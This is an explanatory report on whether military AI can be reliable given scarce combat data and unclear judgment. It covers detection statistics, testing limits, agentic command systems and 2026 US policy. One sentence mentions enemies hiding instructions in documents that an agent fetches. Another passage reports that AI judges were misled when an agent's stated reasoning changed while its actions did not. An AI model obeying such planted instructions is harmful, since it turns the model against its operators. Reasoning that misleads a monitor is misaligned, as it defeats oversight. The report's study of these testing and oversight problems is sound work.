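# Can Military AI Be Reliable With Scarce Combat Data and Unclear Judgment?

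## The argument and the terms it uses

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in satellite and drone images, steer weapons, sort intelligence and draft plans. People disagree about how far they can rely on it. Avi Goldfarb, who holds a chair in AI and healthcare at the University of Toronto's business school, and Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international relations at the Georgia Institute of Technology and a former US Navy intelligence officer, argue for scepticism. They say AI works well where relevant data are plentiful and people can state clearly what they want done, and that both are rare in war. Engineers' standard answer to such worries is to build reliable systems from unreliable parts by duplicating the parts and catching the errors.

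### Learning to recognise a launcher

One military task for AI is finding missile launchers in satellite images. These launchers are trucks that carry, raise and fire a missile. They look small in the images, and the area to search may be as large as a country. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, trained software to find such trucks at air-defence sites in China. In earlier work on the same region, analysts searched for missile sites 81 times faster with machine help than by eye alone.

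The training images were small squares, each covering about 32 metres of ground on a side. People had labelled 2,733 of them as showing launchers and 2,272 as not showing them. A neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, takes in the pixels of one square and puts out a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the square shows a launcher. The training program then compares the estimate with the label and computes a penalty for the error. Cannaday and colleagues used the usual penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.01 if *p* is 0.99 and about 4.6 if *p* is 0.01. The program works out which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, makes the changes, and goes on to the next batch of squares, so nobody has to write rules about wheels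 or launch tubes.

The researchers divided the squares into five parts, trained the network on four, tested it on the fifth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. The network recognised 99.7% of the launchers and rejected 99.4% of the other squares.

That score is impressive, but Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy would still make some 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres, because the software has to classify millions of overlapping squares, nearly all of them empty. The test squares also came from the same collection as the training squares, so a good score on them is evidence about similar images and rather weak evidence about anything else.

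Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is used on. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) describes an example. An experimental US Air Force program had learned to recognise a surface-to-surface missile from images taken at a slant. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down on several missiles. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, the program's accuracy fell to perhaps 25%, while its confidence scores stayed at about 90%.

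The number of examples matters as well as their kind. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025) reports how accurately networks sorted radar images into 40 classes. A general-purpose image network was right about 15% of the time when adjusted with ten labelled examples per class, 62% with a hundred per class, and 99% with the full training set. A network already trained on radar images did better with ten examples per class, but was still right only about 52% of the time.

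### Four components of a decision

After recognising the launcher, commanders must still decide whether to strike it. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), a paper for the US think tank Brookings, divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. In the launcher case, the data is the satellite image, and the prediction is that the object in it is a launcher. Judgment means weighing the value of destroying the launcher against the harm of hitting something else, and so deciding whether to strike. The action is the strike. Military writers describe much the same cycle as the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act).

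"Prediction" here is a statistical term for filling in missing information from the information available. It need not concern the future, so classifying an image or translating a sentence counts. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that nearly every impressive achievement of AI up to 2020 was prediction in this sense. Their paper predates ChatGPT, but Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, applies the same description to systems that generate text, code and pictures.

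Judgment is deciding what outcomes are worth. Lindsay's example is an umbrella: a forecast gives the chance of rain, and whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much one minds getting wet and how much one minds carrying it. With the launcher, a little algebra makes the division of labour exact. Suppose a commander values destroying a real launcher at *V* and sets the harm of hitting something else, say a civilian lorry, at *C*, with no strike counting as zero. If *p* is the probability that the object is a launcher, striking has a positive expected value when

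*pV* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* > *C* / (*V* + *C*).

If the commander holds the mistake to be four times as bad as the success is good, the threshold is 0.8. If 99 times as bad, it is 0.99. A detector that reports 0.9 therefore supports a strike under one valuation and rules it out under the other, and no quantity of satellite images will settle the ratio of *C* to *V*. (The sum is a simplification. The law of war forbids some attacks whatever the expected value.)

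The same calculation shows why clear judgment does not make up for bad data. If the threshold stays at 0.8 and the detector reports 0.9 when only a quarter of its answers are right, as with the Air Force program, the rule still requires a strike. The average result is 0.25*V* − 0.75 × 4*V*, a loss of 2.75*V* per attack, even though the commander's values were definite.

The economic half of the argument is that when something becomes cheaper, the things used with it become more valuable. When the price of bread falls, for example, people buy more butter. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, so Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that two things used with prediction become more valuable: data, and judgment about what to predict and what to do with the answer. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) provides the underlying theory. It assumes that judgment takes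 effort, since someone has to think through the payoff in each situation, and finds that judgment complements prediction as long as judgment is not too difficult. A machine can carry out the whole decision if people can do that thinking beforehand and write down which action follows from which prediction. Otherwise, a person has to judge case by case.

### Where machines have the advantage

Goldfarb and Lindsay distinguish between plentiful and sparse data, and between well-defined and difficult judgment. Their table gives an example of each combination.

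| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation has the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting error |
| **Difficult judgment** | Humans and machines work as a team: intelligence and planning | Humans have the advantage: strategy and command |

Logistics is the most favourable case for military AI because peacetime bureaucracy has already given it standard forms, records and goals. In Georgia Tech's account of the research, the civilian model is the mining company Rio Tinto, whose self-driving trucks run on routes with abundant, predictable traffic data and need people mainly when something blocks the road. Strategy and command are the least favourable case, because commanders have little trustworthy information and the aims are in dispute.

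When the goal is clear but the data are poor, a machine will pursue the goal efficiently using wrong predictions. Goldfarb and Lindsay give the example of an autonomous weapon that fires on civilians or friendly troops. When data are plentiful and judgment is difficult, software can sort and summarise, but people must put much effort into guiding and auditing it. They must also notice when the mission or the surroundings have changed so much that the data no longer apply. A task can therefore move from one combination of data and judgment to another during a campaign, sometimes because the enemy has forced the change.

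### The argument in premises

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal *International Security*, make the case at greater length. Reduced to its steps, and put in terms of reliability, it runs as follows:

1. An AI system will perform a task reliably only if there are good data for the task and people can specify clearly what the right decision is.
2. Military operations often lack enough relevant, current and trustworthy data (the data premise).
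3. In military operations the right decision often cannot be specified clearly in advance (the judgment premise).
4. So AI will be unreliable at many of the tasks that matter most in military operations.

This claim is stronger than any they make in a single sentence. They write mostly about "comparative advantage" and performance that varies from task to task. But they also hold that poor data and difficult judgment are the conditions "most likely during military operations", which extends the argument from some tasks to the important ones.

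Step 1 makes both conditions necessary, so the conclusion follows if either fails. Bad data make the prediction wrong, whereas unclear judgment may leave the prediction correct and only the decision unsettled. It would be odd to call a launcher detector unreliable because officers disagree about whether to bomb the launcher. The judgment premise is therefore a reason against letting machines make decisions, but a much weaker one against using them to recognise things.

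War does not clearly fail every condition for successful automation. Lindsay's 2023 article assesses war against eight such conditions, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Several are more detailed versions of the data premise, such as that large sets of paired inputs and outputs should exist and that the thing to be learned should not change quickly. Another, clear feedback on definable goals, is close to the judgment premise. Lindsay finds war a poor fit for all of these, but concedes that it looks easier than commerce on tolerance for error, since commanders accept that some bombs miss. How much error they accept varies, and a hostage rescue allows little.

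The redundancy reply accepts the premises about data and judgment but denies that the conclusion follows, because an unreliable component does not necessarily make the whole system unreliable. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) takes from Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration, the idea that an organisation that depends on every unit working perfectly must spend enormous effort on each one, whereas overlapping units make total failure less likely and expose one another's mistakes. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design guide from the Australian research agency CSIRO, recommends duplicating AI components, such as brake controllers, because nobody knows during development what data an AI system will meet in use. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), written with autonomous weapons in mind, recommends ensembles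 of diverse models, so that an error in one need not be an error in all, and human organisations with the habits of those that run dangerous technology safely.

The reply, taken far enough, changes what one should measure. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that armies should look past the reliability of the model to how well people and machines work together under uncertainty. Whether any of this helps the launcher detector depends on which parts are combined, since two copies of the Air Force program, both trained on slanted images, would presumably have been wrong about the same missiles.

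### What the authors do not claim

Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI can be useful in war. They expect many organisational tasks to be fully automated, chiefly in logistics and administration, and they expect machine learning to help headquarters cope with more surveillance data than staff can read. In *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest, they list ways AI was already used in the war in Ukraine, including detecting malicious software and helping Western intelligence agencies analyse satellite images and intercepted signals. In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) allows that AI might improve all aspects of military power, including autonomous weapons, but says the hardest judgments are about what is worth killing and dying for.

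Their main conclusion is that if prediction becomes easy to obtain and judgment scarce, armed forces will need more of their members, including junior ones, to exercise more judgment. Lindsay repeated this in March 2026, after the United States had used AI to help select targets in Iran, in an article that Georgia Tech (2026) republished. The article attributes the speed of the American strikes to decades of investment and to the many people who keep the systems running. It also argues that success and failure with such software depend more on organisations than on technology. A fast AI-assisted campaign would therefore count against the argument only if the machines had done well without that human support, or on tasks with poor data and unclear aims.

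Brenner (2026) reaches similar conclusions in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*. Brenner expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasts, but finds that the data needed to avoid strategic surprise are often unavailable and that AI cannot be relied on for judgment.

### Four kinds of system

"Military AI" covers software with little in common. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) review the main types and conclude that a criticism of one will not always apply to another. Lindsay also doubts that the category is coherent and wants each task examined separately. This report must consider four kinds of system separately because the two premises affect them to different degrees.

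Target recognition software identifies objects in images or signals. The data premise applies fully to it. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) notes that such a system might excel in clear weather and fail in fog or against camouflage. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, the American Maven system made correct identifications roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may well do better. The judgment premise applies to whether a truck is a lawful target, but hardly to whether it is a launcher, since that question has a true answer that someone can check.

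Weapon guidance steers a munition to its target. Homing torpedoes and heat-seeking missiles have long corrected their own course. The newer form is last-mile targeting, in which a drone follows its target through the final stretch after jamming has cut the operator's radio link. If a person has chosen the target, most of the judgment is already done, and the main concern is the data premise. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times, in the article that Air Force Times carried, that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. Once the weapon selects targets for itself, both premises apply. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats these AI-powered autonomous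 weapons as a separate class and counts poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings among their risks.

A decision support system gathers information and recommends or ranks options for a human who decides. One example is the Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US officials said that the Pentagon relied on it in 2026 to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Such systems often have abundant data, though it may be stale, and the premise about judgment matters most for them because a ranking of targets contains a view of what matters, whoever put it there. The human is supposed to provide the judgment, but that depends on having time to check and on resisting automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point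 out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover these systems because it presumes, wrongly in their view, that software that only advises leaves human judgment intact.

Language-model planners and agents are the newest kind. A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, and an agent is a language model set up to carry out a series of steps with software tools. These systems overlap with decision support, and one product may contain several kinds. Maven uses image recognition to find possible targets, and human planners have used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, within Maven to sort the information and set priorities. Unlike an image classifier that fails in fog, a language model typically fails by producing a fluent and plausible statement that is false.

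Both premises apply to these planners, the judgment premise more strongly. Written material about war is plentiful, but there are far fewer records of a plan together with what would have happened under the alternatives. A person can correctly label a square of satellite image "launcher" or "not launcher", but competent staff officers may disagree about whether a plan is good even after seeing how it turned out.

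## What reliable means and how much testing can show

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does what its users require under stated conditions and over a stated period or number of uses. A percentage in a sales brochure is therefore only part of what an army needs to know about how often a launcher detector will work. A guidance unit that steers correctly on 99 flights in 100 in clear daylight has a reliability of 0.99 per flight in those conditions. If failures are independent, the chance that it completes 50 such flights without a failure is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Its reliability at night is unknown until it is tested at night.

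President Trump's directive on AI in defence and intelligence, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), defines reliability in nearly the same way, as a system's ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The definition includes no probability or time period, so whoever applies it must still decide how many failures are too many.

### Accuracy, robustness and calibration

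Accuracy is the share of cases in a particular test that a system gets right, whereas reliability is a claim about how the system performs in use. An accurate system can still be unreliable. For example, a detector may identify a launcher correctly but take two minutes to do so, when the launcher drives away after one.

The White House memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. A detector that works only over desert in clear weather may be very reliable there but not robust. That is acceptable in a factory, which can control its own lighting, but it is a problem for an army because it cannot always choose where it fights.

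A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The Air Force program that was given data from an unfamiliar sensor was badly calibrated, since its confidence stayed high when its accuracy fell sharply. Good calibration is not enough either. If one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, a program that gives every vehicle a 1% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish launchers from other vehicles.

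### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a drone photographs 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, and the detector flags 90 of the launchers. Its recall, the share of real targets it finds, is 90%. The detector also flags 198 of the other 9,900 vehicles. These mistakes are called false positives, or false alarms, and the false-positive rate is 2%.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
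|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged objects that really are targets. Here it is 90 out of 288, about 31%, so an officer who treats every flag as a target will be wrong more than two times in three. The detector is still 97.9% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, so accuracy can be misleading when targets are rare.

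In general, if *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, meaning the share of targets among all the objects, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The base rate depends on the place being searched, so engineers cannot build it into the detector. If half of 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the same detector would produce 4,500 correct flags and 100 false ones, a precision of 98%. Test sets often have a similar mix. In the study of Chinese missile sites, more than half of the labelled squares showed launchers. A buyer who sees 98% precision in such a test will get 31% when searching a province where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, even if every new picture looks just like the old ones. For the same reason, confidence scores that are accurate for an even mix are far too high when targets are rare.

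### Good enough for what?

A purchasing contract might set fixed thresholds, such as a recall of at least 90% and a false-positive rate of at most 2%. Testers can check these figures, and the seller cannot change them later. But the two figures don't determine the precision or how many vehicles the list wrongly includes.

Another standard is the performance of the people who do the job now. This standard does not demand perfection from machines when no analyst is perfect. The Maven system of 2024 would have failed it, because it did worse than human analysts. The comparison is fair only if the people see the same images and have realistic time to look at them. Averages also hide how errors spread, since a fault in a program appears wherever the program runs, while an analyst's bad habit affects only that analyst's work.

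The standard that best fits the decision is based on the consequences of each kind of error, so the same detector can pass in one situation and fail in another. Suppose an analyst needs half a minute to check a vehicle. Checking all 10,000 would take 83 hours, while checking the 288 flagged ones takes less than two and a half, and each false alarm wastes only half a minute. The detector is therefore an excellent search tool, unless the ten launchers it missed can shoot down the aircraft that come next. Analysts won't catch those misses, because nobody will look at the pictures the detector left out.

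If the same detector selected targets to fire at, it would trigger 288 strikes, 198 of them on something other than a launcher. The earlier strike calculation gave thresholds of 80% and 99%, depending on how bad a mistake was assumed to be. To reach 80% precision, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.23%, and to reach 99%, it would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* likewise argues that whether a 5% error rate is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. Recommendations are safer only if someone has time to question them.

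### How many clean trials?

A short calculation shows why it is much harder to prove that a detector has achieved a false-positive rate of 1 in 11,000 than to write that rate into a contract.

Let *p* be the probability that a system fails on any one trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, the tester asks how large *p* could be before such a run would have been a surprise, and the usual convention counts anything with a chance below 5% as a surprise. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

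*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If a system has had no failures in *n* independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This bound is the highest rate still consistent with the results at that confidence level, and the true rate may be far lower.

After 30 trials without a failure, a system's true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one trial fails. If the engineers then repair the fault, they have changed the system and, strictly, have to start counting again. To show that the detector meets its limit of fewer than 1 false alarm per 11,000 ordinary vehicles, testers would need to run it on about 33,000 such vehicles without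 a false alarm.

These numbers are manageable for software that sorts stored images, but ruinous for a missile that costs a million dollars a shot. The Pentagon judges whether technology is mature on a nine-step scale of "technology readiness levels", and a program can reach level seven by demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment. *Rethinking Technological Readiness* objects that a single demonstration may not expose an AI system's weak points, and that testers may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases to establish statistical confidence. One demonstration without a failure establishes, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than 95%.

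The rule also requires the trials to be independent and to take place under conditions like those of use. Three thousand images from 30 flights are not 3,000 independent trials if all the images from a flight share the same sun, dust and camera angle. In the extreme case, where the detector gets all of a flight's images right or all of them wrong, the test amounts to 30 trials and the bound returns to about 10%. Simulation can supply many more trials, but the bound then applies only to the simulated conditions. An enemy makes it harder to match the conditions of use. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is an average over the cases in the test, and an enemy who discovers a paint scheme that defeats the detector will put it on every truck, so that average will no longer hold.

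Engineers have long known that such testing has limits. Regulators want failures that would bring down an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single test unit. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish such figures. The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini gave a rule of thumb in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*: if all we know about a program is that it has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is about even. They also found that adding other evidence, such as a careful development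 process or a good record with similar products, could not support claims of failure rates near one in a billion hours.

Few military systems need to be nearly as reliable as an airliner. Fifty-nine firings in a row without a failure are enough to show that a munition works at least 95% of the time, and many commanders would accept that. It is harder to test for rare, grave mistakes, especially false engagements, which are attacks on anything other than a lawful and intended target. The tolerable rate for these errors is low, and the situations that produce them are the hardest for testers to stage.

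### Systems that plan and use tools

This arithmetic works only if a tester can define one trial, repeat it on the same system and recognise a failure. Testers can usually do this with an image classifier. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined what tests of such systems could establish. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and concluded that agents weaken every one.

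The assumption of independence fails first, because each step an agent takes supplies the input for the next. A small early variation can therefore change everything after it. Two headquarters staffs who give a planning agent the same problem may get different plans, even though neither has made a mistake. The proper unit of testing is therefore the whole run, which Richard and colleagues call a trajectory. An agent that takes 3,000 correct steps over 60 runs has passed at most 60 trials, so its failure rate could still be about 5% per run.

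The system can also change after testing. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the sea around a group of warships. When the watch changes, the new officer inherits that picture, including conclusions the software drew earlier and stored alongside the sightings. This memory affects what the agent does next, but it did not exist during testing. The version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Wiping the memory would keep the old test results valid, but the navy wanted the agent for its ability to remember.

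The same agent decides which ships and aircraft to query for data. If a tester changes the weather to see how it affects the agent's performance, the agent may query different sensors, and the tester can't tell whether the weather or the choice of sensors caused the result. An agent that fetches documents can also fetch instructions that an enemy has hidden in them. In a coalition, new systems may join after testing ends.

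Recognising a failure is perhaps the deepest problem. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two moves of units. One shifts a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A standard method would class both as "reassign a unit" and test only one example. In another scenario, an agent changes the priorities of several headquarters at once, and the output looks the same whether the agent has responded to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. Without a specified right decision, the tester cannot mark the machine's answers. The judgment premise therefore applies to testing as well, though Goldfarb and Lindsay do not stress this.

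Testing the parts separately helps less than it does with ordinary machinery. Three agents may produce plans for supplies, strikes and reconnaissance that are each sound alone but assume different positions for the same forces. The contradiction appears only when someone puts the plans together.

Testers can have another language model score the agent's runs, but that judge needs testing too. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which rewording the marking instructions changed the verdicts, and others in which changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. They think such judges are better suited to exploration and sorting than to certification.

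Testing can still support narrower claims, for example that an agent performs one defined role within stated limits, that it obeys fixed rules before any high-consequence action, and that its results vary from run to run by a known amount. Makers of driverless cars similarly specify the roads, speeds and weather for which they have tested a car. Keeping a system within such limits is harder in war, because the enemy is trying to push it outside them. Some of the evidence must also come from monitoring after the system enters service.

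The study bases its argument on documents and a dozen interviews. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Their argument is weakest where a hasty reader might take "weakened" to mean useless. Testers would still learn a good deal about an agent's first hours of work from three thousand complete runs, each starting with an empty memory, but much less about its third week.

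### What the United States now requires

American policy in 2026 calls for both faster adoption of AI and proof that it is reliable. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum of 9 January, sets out the first demand, using the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to make arrangements with suppliers so that the latest models can be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also listed test, evaluation and certification among the areas in which officials must eliminate "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by Congress in statute, including the department's own testing rules.

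Thirty days can be enough for some kinds of testing. Running 3,000 trials in that time means 100 a day, which is easy for software that labels images, provided the labelled images exist. For an agent that supports a planning exercise lasting several days, it would mean running hundreds of exercises at once, with enough qualified officers to mark them.

The second demand came from the White House memorandum of 5 June. It required all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and told the agencies to put rigorous testing in place. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, and gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. It also called for a national AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Another clause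 required that no company be able to modify a system materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This matters for testing because a supplier could otherwise update a system after it was tested, leaving the government unknowingly using a version it had never tested.

Commentators have read the memorandum in opposite ways. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift from putting caution first to putting speed first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it, together with an executive order issued the same week, as a sign of more caution. The two readings start from different points of comparison. The memorandum puts more emphasis on speed than the Biden administration memorandum it replaced, but it insists on testing in a way that the January strategy did not.

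The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined whether the department carries out such instructions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) covers "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The division in charge is meant to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. By February it had filled three of its ten authorised posts and was unlikely to fill the rest, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

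EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including automatic target recognition and agents. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use and four had not. The latter four may be the greater worry, because a team that has found no risks in a military AI system has probably not looked hard enough.

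Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force respondent complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. A tester who doesn't know what a model was trained on cannot tell which conditions are new to it, or whether the test cases were in its training data.

GAO cautions that ten projects out of at least 378 cannot represent the department. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before either of the 2026 directives, so it shows the state of oversight when the push for speed began, not the effects of that push. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a separate GAO audit of weapons in general and reports that the Pentagon's independent testing office had only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts on its oversight list in February 2026.

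### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The argument has some merit, because soldiers go on using the old detector while testers examine a new one. If the old detector misses 20 launchers a day and the new one misses 10, soldiers miss 900 more launchers during three months of testing. An enemy who changes tactics every few weeks can also make a careful test obsolete before it ends. The strategy also calls for giving operators software and collecting their feedback within days, which would yield evidence from conditions that testers struggle to imitate.

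The first of these arguments depends on the new model being better, which the test was supposed to establish. Also, if a new model arrives every few months, the last one's clean record is at best indirect evidence about its successor, and a user may never have a model that has completed 3,000 relevant trials.

Feedback from the field depends on users discovering errors. An analyst who rejects a false alarm can report it within seconds, but a unit that strikes the wrong building may not learn of the mistake for weeks, if ever. The department's chosen measures may not reveal such errors either. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as promising that "deployment velocity metrics" would become the new benchmarks for programs. Those metrics measure how quickly software reaches its users. The strategy also asks for figures on usage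 and mission impact, but people may use a convenient tool heavily whether or not it is right.

The case for speed is therefore good for software that searches images or drafts routine documents, where mistakes do little harm and someone sees them, but poor for software that selects what to attack. The January strategy applies the same 30-day goal to models regardless of their use.

Faster testing would ease the conflict somewhat. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the department test weapons repeatedly throughout development, using digital twins (detailed computer models of the real system). As of March 2026, the department planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year.

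## Why combat data are scarce, out of date or unlike the next fight

According to the data premise, war rarely supplies enough relevant cases for the engineer who trains a system or the tester who needs 3,000 of them. People who complain about military data can mean different things. A navy may have too few pictures of a new submarine, a target list may be five years old, drone video may be unlabelled or kept secret by another agency, or all the pictures may come from a different desert than the one where the system will be used. These defects harm a trained system in different ways, and collecting more of the same data fixes only some of them.

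### Too few, too old, mislabelled or locked away

A network trained on few examples can reduce its training error by learning coincidences. If engineers have ten pictures of a launcher, all taken at dawn, long shadows may distinguish launchers from lorries as well as launch tubes do. A network that relies on the shadows gets all ten pictures right but fails on pictures taken at noon. Whitty (2022), a US Marine officer, points out in *The Battle with Data* that civilian developers had thousands or even millions of labelled pictures of birds and stop signs. Military developers may lack the time and staff to label as much data from unusual sensors.

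Enemies also hide their most valuable weapons, which are often rare anyway, as Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) observe in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, a paper on decision support systems. They add that software meant to predict uprisings has at most a few hundred past uprisings to learn from, however many news reports and social media posts about them it takes in.

Some combat data were accurate when recorded but no longer are. A network trained on old images learns what last decade's tanks looked like. If a system consults a database with an outdated entry, the software can work correctly and still give a false answer, as Air Force Times suggests happened before an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. If 1% of the entries in a target list become false each month, about 11% are false after a year and 30% after three. No single expiry date suits the whole list,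 because bridges stay in place for decades while a mobile launcher's recorded position may be useless within an hour. Data on a commander's own forces can also be out of date, since units with poor communications may not report their positions accurately.

When labels are wrong, training penalises the network for right answers. Suppose the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the labelled answer. If labellers get 10% of labels wrong at random, the network minimises its average penalty by answering 0.9 where it should be certain. Random mistakes therefore mostly lower the network's confidence. Consistent mistakes do more damage. If labellers mark every lorry under a tarpaulin as a launcher, the network learns to do the same, and the test counts each mistake as correct because the same people labelled the test images.

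Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video, had trouble labelling its data from the start. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, told The Wire China that the team first used volunteers from the armed services. Their labels were inconsistent, and some volunteers got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms then did the work with varying success. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

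Labellers can identify a vehicle in a picture, but they can seldom tell from it whether the people inside are enemies. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle American personnel had missed during the 2019 raid on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly recognised a vehicle, but anyone training a later system on that footage would have to decide whether to label the men as fighters or civilians.

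Sometimes good data exist but the people training the system cannot get at them. Brenner lists classification barriers among the reasons intelligence agencies lack adequate data. The Maven team had access to several years of old drone video, but it was stored in cupboards and the team could not feed it into current systems. To collect new footage, for example from helicopters, they had to persuade one organisation after another to give permission. A system trained on whatever data its makers could obtain may have learned from a poor sample of what it will meet. Probasco and colleagues describe a related problem, in which one platform sends so many readings from a single sensor in one area that both people and computers give that source too much weight.

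Orders and money can do more to open up locked-away data than to reveal an enemy's secrets. By 2026, about 179 data feeds went into the Maven Smart System, according to Manson in the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

### When the next fight looks different

Distribution shift can make a system fail even if its makers had millions of recent, accurately labelled and freely shared examples. The inputs may look new, as when snow covers tanks that the network has seen only on sand. The base rate may change, which can sharply reduce precision even if every picture looks familiar. Or the same appearance may come to mean something else, as when an army starts moving ammunition in bread vans. Training on old pictures of bread vans then does harm, because it teaches the network to ignore the vans.

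Suppose a system is right in 95% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If a share *s* of the cases is familiar, its overall accuracy is

0.95*s* + 0.30(1 − *s*).

Testers often draw their cases from the same collection as the training data, so suppose 95% of the test cases are familiar. If the system is right on 95% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones, it scores 0.9025 + 0.015, or about 92%. In a war where only 40% of cases are familiar, it scores 0.38 + 0.18, or 56%. The score falls because the mix of cases has changed, while the system's accuracy on each type has stayed the same.

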